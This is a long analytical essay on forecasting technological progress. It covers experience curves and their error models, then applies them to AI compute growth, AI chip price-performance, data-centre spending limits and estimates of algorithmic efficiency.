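The errors were large from the start and grew with the forecast horizon. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the square root of the error rose linearly, by about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster than linearly. Nagy and colleagues illustrate this with electricity from home solar systems, using the exponential-in-time model and data up to 2009. They forecast a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error thus grew from a factor of two to about a factor of five in ten years. These ranges show typical errors, so actual prices could fall outside them.

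Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different statistical model. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, so forecasts start from the latest cost instead of a line fitted to all past data. When one of the two models was too optimistic, the other still usually was too, and by a similar amount. The experience curve did slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

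In this test, Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curve the actual growth of production in the years it was forecasting. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which would add errors. Since the two models performed about equally well, someone who expects business as usual should therefore prefer the exponential-in-time model, which needs only the date. But deciding how much to produce requires the experience curve, and requires that production actually causes costs to fall.

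Other researchers have found a clearer difference between forecasts based on experience and forecasts based on time. In an earlier test that Lafond and colleagues cite, Alberth found the experience curve far superior. He forecast costs after a given number of doublings of production, while Lafond and colleagues forecast costs at a given date. Funk and Magee favoured time, because some technologies improved considerably before anyone produced them in quantity. Magee and co-authors also found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. But they measured experience by patents per year, so their result is weaker evidence against an experience curve based on production.

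### How wide a forecast should be

A forecaster who extends a trend needs to know how far it could go wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + trend + random shock

Forecasters more usually fit a line through the data and treat a bad year as a temporary departure, so their next forecast returns to the line. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so if a shortage doubles the price this year, the next forecast starts from the doubled price.

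Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, τ (tau) the number of years ahead, and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores a correction for small samples, the expected squared error of the forecast is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which grows the further the trend is extended. With five past changes, the bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. In the twenty-year forecast, 80% of the expected squared error comes from misestimating the trend. This source of error is larger than future shocks whenever the forecast covers a longer period than the record. This rule is useful for AI, where many of the records are only a few years long.

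Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by hindcasting, using five past changes at a time to make 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been if each year's shock were independent. Shocks evidently tend to persist, so a good year is more often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let 63% of each shock carry over into the following year. They chose that figure to match the errors, which makes the fit less impressive, though this single number made the formula match across all twenty horizons. Progress at long horizons also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but the evidence for this is weak.

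Farmer and Lafond then used the corrected formula to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. Based on 33 years of past changes, their figures imply a middle estimate of about 15 cents in 2030 and a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The top of the range is about sixty times the bottom, even though solar power was one of the best-known cases of steady improvement and had a long record by the standards of this field.

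### Nordhaus's objection

None of these tests shows that production causes costs to fall. The climate economist William Nordhaus objected to experience curves on this ground in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). He warned against their growing use in energy and climate models, which need to estimate how policy will affect the cost of technologies.

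He argues that a good's cost can fall for reasons unrelated to its production, such as better materials or discoveries in other industries. He adds that people buy more of a good when it gets cheaper, so falling costs cause some of the growth in production. A curve fitted to cost and production data mixes both effects with any real learning.

A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. Suppose outside discoveries cut the cost of a product by 5% a year and producers learn nothing from making it. Demand grows by 10% a year, plus a further 1% for each 1% fall in price. Output then grows by about 15% a year, so b = 5/15 and the fitted learning rate is about 21%, close to the classic figure for aircraft. But a government that doubled production to cut the cost by a fifth would get no reduction from the extra output.

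Including both time and cumulative production in the formula usually fails to separate their effects. When production grows steadily, the two are almost perfectly correlated, so small random variations in the data determine which one appears to matter. In Nordhaus's estimates, the effect of experience changed by more than a factor of ten for some products once he added time. The combined formula's poor forecasts in Nagy and colleagues' test probably have the same cause.

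### Evidence from wartime production

To separate the effect of learning on costs from the effect of time, researchers need a period in which production changed abruptly for reasons other than price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the United States went on to make about two thirds of the equipment produced by both sides. Needs at the front largely determined what the armed forces ordered, and a War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders later fell, often suddenly, so cumulative production did not follow a smooth exponential.

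Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and dropped steeply the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle fell more or less throughout, and they form a roughly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. This counts against economies of scale as the explanation, because hours per vehicle should then have risen when output dropped. It doesn't rule out a simple trend over time. To test for that, Lafond and colleagues needed many products with different production histories.

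They assembled three sets of data. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, some of them from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 products, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third has price indices for ten branches or groupings of the War Department. The table converts their estimates into learning rates, with and without a separate time trend in the formula.

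| Data | Learning rate, production only | Learning rate, with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In the wartime data, demand did not depend much on price, yet costs still fell faster where production had accumulated faster. At least some of the learning is therefore real, which answers one half of Nordhaus's objection. The data confirm the other half, because leaving out time exaggerated the learning rate in all three data sets. For unit costs and contract prices, the true rate was little more than half the fitted one. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps the conclusion that experience and time mattered in roughly similar proportions.

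The result for contract prices is the least reliable. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was too wide to exclude their main estimate. They also had to guess how much of each product manufacturers made before the war. The share due to time usually rises under other plausible guesses, but stays below about 70%.

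In the labour data, the time trend alone accounted for a fall in hours per unit of about 2% a month, or more than 20% a year. That is faster than general technical progress, so the trend probably also reflects new machinery and other effects of mobilisation. Lafond and colleagues had no data on research spending for individual products, and they make no claim about why experience lowers costs. The factories they studied mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while many modern industries replace the design every few years.

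If the even split between production and time holds more widely, faster growth in production speeds up the fall in cost less than an experience curve fitted in the usual way would suggest. Doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would make the cost fall about one and a half times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

Even where learning is real, it isn't obvious whose production counts. Wright studied one aircraft model in one plant, but many later studies use world output. Irwin and Klenow examined this question for memory chips in 1994. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary, they found that firms benefited strongly from other firms' production, including that of firms in other countries, but that experience with one generation of chip helped with the next in only two of seven cases. If so, manufacturers had to relearn much of their craft with each generation, and the steady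 fall in the cost of memory over decades must owe a lot to new designs and processes as well as to practice with existing ones.

Learning is also less regular than the formula suggests. A study of the Seattle plant where Boeing made the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped rising once production slowed, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the earlier gains. A later study of Liberty ships, long a standard example of learning by doing, attributed most of the improvement to more capital equipment. Lafond and colleagues did not find the Boeing pattern across their wider data, but found that the effect of experience varied widely between products.

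### Each technology has its own rate

In data from Nagy and colleagues, beer and offshore gas pipelines improve exponentially, as chips do, though much more slowly. Exponential improvement therefore isn't rare in their data, although they quote Bill Gates as remarking that it is and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". People often share his view that computing is an exception among technologies.

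Costs fall at very different rates across technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, they fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 30% for laser diodes, 10% for solar modules, and between 2% and 10% for most chemicals. Some technologies don't get cheaper at all. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in the 2010s as in 1890, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive after the first commercial plants. Christopher Magee and co-authors, including Singh and Triulzi, hold that each technology improves at its own fairly stable yearly rate.

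Farmer and Lafond's tests support the claim that rates are stable. Their forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record from four yearly changes to sixteen, by about as much as they would have if the rates had never changed. If rates had drifted, a short recent record would have given better forecasts than a long one, because the older data would have been misleading. Some technologies did break with their old trends, but not often enough or by enough to make the method useless.

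This evidence is biased towards successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly been getting cheaper, since those were the ones they wanted to forecast. The data came mainly from earlier publications, and researchers seldom publish a cost curve for a technology that failed. Most of the chemical series come from a 1972 book. The tests are therefore better evidence of how steadily a successful technology improves than of how likely a new one is to succeed.

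By these standards, it would be normal for AI to have its own rate of progress, even one faster than that of transistors. DNA sequencing already improved faster than transistors, with its cost falling by a factor of about 2.3 a year. People have claimed that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. That would put AI at the top of the list without requiring a new kind of law, although the comparison is between a cost and a length of time.

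A lasting rise in the rate would be more unusual, because the tests mostly found a constant rate. The main exception is computing itself, which makes such a rise harder to rule out for AI. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over long spans, including work by Nordhaus and by Nagy, found improvement faster than exponential. They suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for periods of up to about fifty years.

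It takes a long record to recognise a lasting rise in a fast-moving technology's rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less evenly. For each percentage point of yearly improvement (measured in logarithms), the typical yearly shock, or deviation from the trend, grows by about three quarters of a point. For DNA sequencing, the shocks were as large as the trend, so a year at double the usual pace and a year with no progress were both ordinary. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 covers only about a year. The comparison between technology prices and AI progress is rough, because prices fluctuate for reasons that don't affect benchmark scores. But shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, so even a second fast year would be weaker evidence of a new rate than it seems.

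## AI computing power: better chips and more money

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year. But training compute is a quantity, not a cost, and a company can double it without any technical progress by paying for twice as many chips. A fair comparison with Moore's law therefore has to separate the growth due to better chips from the growth due to bigger budgets.

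### From Moore's pace to fivefold a year

Training compute used to grow at roughly the pace of Moore's law. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for more than 100 milestone systems. It doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, though that estimate is based on only 19 systems. Growth accelerated around 2010, as researchers took up deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and the doubling time dropped to about six months.

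OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. Within two months, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) argued that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. The pace did not last. OpenAI's trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that spent most of its compute on simulated games. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown about 450-fold in the two and a half years between them.

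Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI fitted one line to two groups of systems. From late 2015, a few large companies trained models with about 100 times the compute of everyone else's. The compute used for these large models then grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. A line from the ordinary systems to the first of the large models is therefore too steep. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident about the division into two groups, and the slower growth among the large models could be noise, since there were only 16 of them.

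In 2024, Epoch AI looked again, with three times as much data, at models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. Their compute had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010, but a trend that slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018 fitted the data better. Epoch AI also tried a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising, but it fitted these models worse than an exponential curve every time. For the wider set of notable models, Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration. The compute used for language models grew more than ninefold a year from 2017, mostly because they started small. That growth slowed to about fivefold a year around 2020, once they had caught up with the largest systems of other kinds.

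The current estimate of fivefold annual growth, with a 90% range of four to six, continues that pace. Evidence for the last year or so is thin because it depends on what companies disclose. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On trend, someone should have completed a run five times that size by then. The largest data centre had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could complete such a run in a little over three months at 40% of their peak speed. Either companies kept larger runs private or they used the machines for something else, such as serving customers.

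### Splitting the growth into its parts

The compute in a training run is a product of four things:

training compute = speed per chip × number of chips × length of run × share of peak speed achieved

Epoch AI measured how fast the first three grew for the ten largest models at each date since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 0.34 | about a quarter |
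| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.52 | about two fifths |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 0.43 | about a third |
| All three multiplied | 3.65x | 1.29 | |

Training compute grew 4.17-fold a year in the same data, which is more than the three factors multiplied together. Most of the gap comes from missing records. Epoch AI knows the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others, so each row is based on a slightly different set of models. For models where it knows all three factors, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. The share of their chips' peak speed that developers reach may also be growing about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI has that figure for only 22 models.

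The chips in these training runs got 1.41x faster each year, which matches the Moore's law pace of doubling every two years. The rest of the growth in computing power came from using more chips and running them for longer.

Leading AI supercomputers show the same pattern. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of these machines grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The chips improved faster here than in the table above partly because the leading machines use the best chips on sale. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power use 2.0-fold. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the trends are rough, but the two machines at either end of it still illustrate the pattern.

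| | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (16-bit) | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57x |
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7x |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23x |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35x |

Colossus, built by xAI, was 57 times as fast as the US government's Summit and cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar improved only 1.6-fold in six years. That understates the progress, because public laboratories often get discounts. Pilz and colleagues also say their cost estimates could be off by a factor of three. Across all the leading machines, performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year.

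Epoch AI currently estimates that the cost of training a frontier model is rising 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar buys 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43 times as much compute every year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending then accounts for 78% of the growth and cheaper compute for 22%. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier estimate, that the cost of hardware and energy for training had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, that puts spending's share at about 60%. By either estimate, most of the gap between the growth of AI compute and Moore's law comes from extra money and the electricity to run what it buys. These are inputs, like the extra researchers who kept transistor density on trend.

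The growth also took ingenuity. According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, most researchers between 2012 and 2014 could train a model on no more than eight chips. For some years after that, adding chips beyond a hundred or so brought little benefit. Researchers had to work out how to spread one training run over thousands of chips before anyone could usefully spend billions on them. Even with that technique, developers still have to pay for each further doubling in the number of chips.

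### What a dollar buys

Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, is the part of the growth that most resembles the cost curves of other technologies. Epoch AI added up the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The result rose by 49% a year (with a 90% range of 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher merely by using shorter numbers.

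That rate is good but not unprecedented. When the cost of a transistor was falling by 39% a year, a dollar bought 64% more transistors each year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.3 doublings. If the cumulative total has grown at the same rate, the cost of computing has fallen by roughly 26% with each doubling of that total, which is between the rates for solar modules (23%) and memory chips (38%). Three years of data can't establish an experience curve, and Nordhaus's objection fully applies, but these figures can be explained without a separate law for AI chips.

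The gains behind this average were also uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to either period alone would have given a badly wrong forecast for the next few years. The longer record is steadier. Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, or again about 49% a year.

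These are prices, so they include the seller's profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google pays only manufacturing cost and its partners' margins for the chips it designs, so part of that gap is Nvidia's margin. If competition cut that margin, price-performance would make a one-time jump.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

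Jensen Huang told an audience at Nvidia's annual conference that "there's a new law going on". The Chip Letter traces the name "Huang's law" from that talk to a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column, which defined it as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years. That rate is hardly faster than Moore's law. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, makes the stronger claim in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (Dally, 2023) that performance on inference (running a trained model) doubles every year and rose a thousandfold in ten years.

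Dally has broken the gain down into four factors, which Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports for Nvidia:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2 (sparsity) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) = 1,000

The factor of 16 came from less precise arithmetic. Neural networks work nearly as well with short numbers as with long ones, so Nvidia moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. The circuitry of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so numbers a quarter as long need about a sixteenth of the area. By the same reasoning, going from 8 bits to 4 could bring another factor of four, and Dally's slides describe an experimental 4-bit chip. After that, only two more halvings are possible before numbers reach a single bit. New number formats took three to four years to come into widespread use in past cycles, according to Epoch AI.

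Complex instructions reduce the energy a chip uses on overhead. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and bring in the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules by Dally's figures. A single multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead used to take twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. A matrix instruction performs a whole block of multiplications at once, with 160 picojoules of arithmetic for the same 30 of overhead. This suits neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplication, but there is little more to save, since removing the remaining overhead completely would reduce energy use by about 16%.

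Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can do this when half of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are zero in a regular pattern. This doubles the chips' theoretical speed, but developers benefit only if they can force the weights into that pattern without making the model worse. More sparsity is possible in principle, and Dally expects further gains from it.

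That leaves a 2.5x gain for the move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing, a doubling about every seven and a half years. Smaller transistors have contributed surprisingly little to the improvement in AI chips. Gains from manufacturing will probably be no faster in the next decade, because TSMC's transistor density is now growing so slowly.

The thousandfold figure is also the most favorable one available. It compares 32-bit arithmetic on a chip from 2012 with 8-bit sparse arithmetic on the H100. The H100's rate for 16-bit numbers without sparsity is a quarter as high, which makes the gain about 250-fold, or a doubling every 15 months. Fast arithmetic is also useful only if the data arrives in time, and at top speed the H100 could perform more than 1,300 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. Chipmakers try to narrow that gap by putting stacks of high-bandwidth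 memory in the same package as the processor. Newer packages also hold two large processors instead of one, so performance per "chip" rises partly because each one contains more silicon, which also raises its price.

Dally is confident that the pace will continue, and suggests looking for gains in shorter numbers, more sparsity, and better memory and communication circuits. He may be right that good gains remain, but number formats and instructions together supplied a factor of 200, and the gains from instructions are nearly used up. Another thousandfold improvement would need sources that he doesn't list. Moore faced the same difficulty in his 1975 forecast, when designers had almost run out of wasted space to remove.

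### How long spending and power can keep growing

In 2018 OpenAI thought spending was far from its absolute limits, because the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware of all kinds. In July 2026 FactSet (2026) expected five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to make more than $690 billion of capital investments in their 2026 financial years. If the cost of the leading supercomputer grew 1.9x a year, it would rise from $7 billion in 2025 to about $200 billion in 2030 and more than $4 trillion in 2035. Nobody expects the 2035 figure, so growth in spending has to slow within a decade.

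One source of growth, longer training runs, may run out sooner. The length of the longest runs has grown 1.4x to 1.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.3x to 3.6x a year instead of 5x.

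Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main constraint. If their trend continued, a single machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they thought developers would have to spread training over several sites. So far, limited power has not kept the largest sites below the trend. Extrapolating from 2025, they projected a machine equal to 500,000 H100s by June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000 in May 2026, and by November its dashboard listed Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.5 million. The two sources count H100 equivalents somewhat differently, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large. Since August 2024, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months.

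The total supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the largest sites. The capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Memory is one possible bottleneck. According to a note by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), DRAM, the memory that AI processors need, is in short supply, and only three companies make most of it, so they can charge more. An analyst's note is weak evidence of how long a shortage will last, but higher memory prices would lower the performance per dollar of every AI system.

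The financial limit is easier to measure. Capital spending by the five companies has been growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, according to Epoch AI figures that The Decoder reports. On those trends, spending would exceed cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. This seems to have happened a little earlier, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) found spending above cash flow by the second quarter. Amazon had only $1.2 billion of cash left after investment in the year to March, against about $26 billion a year before, according to The Next Web (2026). The companies are still very profitable, but they now depend partly on outside investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and others have sold bonds or leased equipment.

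Defenders of the spending reply that revenue has grown along with it. Epoch AI found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies rose more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024, or about threefold a year, which is close to the growth in training costs. Pilz and colleagues describe a loop in which investment produces better models, which attract users and then more investment. This is a good argument for AI developers, but a weaker one for the companies that own most of the data centres, whose cash flow comes largely from older businesses and is growing by only a quarter a year. They are relying on tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing fast enough to pay the rent. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so the owners have to commit the money long before they know whether their tenants can pay.

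Annual growth of 70% in spending and 49% in price-performance multiplies to 2.5x, which matches the recent growth in new AI capacity. If investors lost patience and spending could grow only as fast as the companies' own cash flow, at 23% a year, new capacity would grow about 1.8x a year (1.23 × 1.49). It would then double every 14 months instead of every nine, still faster than Moore's law.

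## Training experiments on algorithmic efficiency

Developers who can't afford more chips can still train better models by improving their methods and data. Researchers express each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 3x if the old method needs three times as many operations to do equally well. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of efficiency growth range from under 2x to 60x a year. Experiments that try to explain the gains suggest that many depend on the growth in compute.

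### Why the estimates range so widely

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the two older estimates that most of the debate starts from. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithmic efficiency had grown about 3x a year, for a total of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. Doubling every two years would have given about 45x over the same period.

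The 3x estimate assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that they plainly didn't, and that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, a statistical fit can't easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. Anson Ho, who worked on the estimate, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

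Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one capability score and related it to training compute:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute improves the score, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation share a training recipe. The estimate of how fast b rose comes from the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of e^((yearly rise in b) / k). With b rising by 0.297 a year and k at 0.168, that factor is about 6.

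Because k divides the exponent, a small error in k greatly changes the estimated yearly gain. The three Llama generations give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20 and yearly gains from 4x to 20x, and the full uncertainty range is 1x to 50x. The choice of models also affects the central estimate, which rose to 9x when Ho and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of those with the highest scores.

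The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. For each level on a benchmark index, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median estimate from these lines is 16x a year and a weighted average is 57x, but estimates for individual levels range from about 2x to 30,000x.

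In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the result on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Excluding both lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain, including that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and that newer models often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The critic forecast a further 13-fold fall in training compute over the following year, but said this would overstate the real progress.

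MIRI's estimate, unlike the others, is a catch-up rate, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from. A catch-up rate of 60x is therefore compatible with much slower progress at the frontier.

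Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. Two are about training, but the third, based on prices, is about running models and mostly reflects distillation.

Ho's own best guess is that efficiency improves 10x a year once post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) is included. His 80% range is 2x to 50x, and he says his estimate could easily change. He also finds the 10x figure odd, because DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2 and should therefore be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't that different.

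### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find where the gains in algorithmic efficiency came from. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The model is a Transformer, the design used in nearly all language models since 2017, in which information can pass directly to each token from any earlier one.

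| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44x |
| Placement of normalisation | Rescales signals before each layer, not after | 1.87x |
| Optimiser | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments over time | under 1.05x |

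These gains are modest, and they don't multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the components returned to their older forms at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplication.

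They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would work even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who swapped old parts into a modern car one by one would overestimate how much each part's age matters, because some of the lost performance would come from the mismatch. This is a problem for any estimate that multiplies the gains reported in separate papers, since researchers usually test a new component in an otherwise up-to-date model.

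Most of the 22,000x remains unexplained even with generous allowances for what Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test. They took three figures from other people's work: 2x for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives about 76x.

### Gains that grow with compute

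The missing factor of 290 could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × (training compute)⁻ᵃ

The 1.9 is the floor for loss on this text. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The post-2017 components therefore hardly changed the slope, but the switch from LSTM to Transformer did. At equal loss, the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so it more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

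A second innovation of this kind changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that model and text should grow about equally. At large scales, following the older advice loses more efficiency as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using published formulas. They had to assume that developers had followed the older advice, though for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

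They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute they give for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a gain of 352x, the rebalancing for 3.7x, and everything else for 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. The first two, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The older figure of 22,000x is 6.5 times larger, and better data or many small unmeasured improvements might explain the difference.

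The 88% is much less certain than the finding that the advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues observed the growth directly, but their experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale at which they report the total. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x. With the curves' coefficients fixed instead, it could range from 17x to 2,160,000x. They also note that few people have tried to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

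Commentators often quote larger numbers from the first version of the paper. That version, summarised in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extended the curves to 2 × 10²³ operations, where the total exceeded 20,000x.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade, compared with the 32-fold improvement Moore's law gives in ten years. A researcher with a small budget may therefore have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips, while a company whose training runs grew every year saw its efficiency improve thousands of times over.

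### Progress relative to what?

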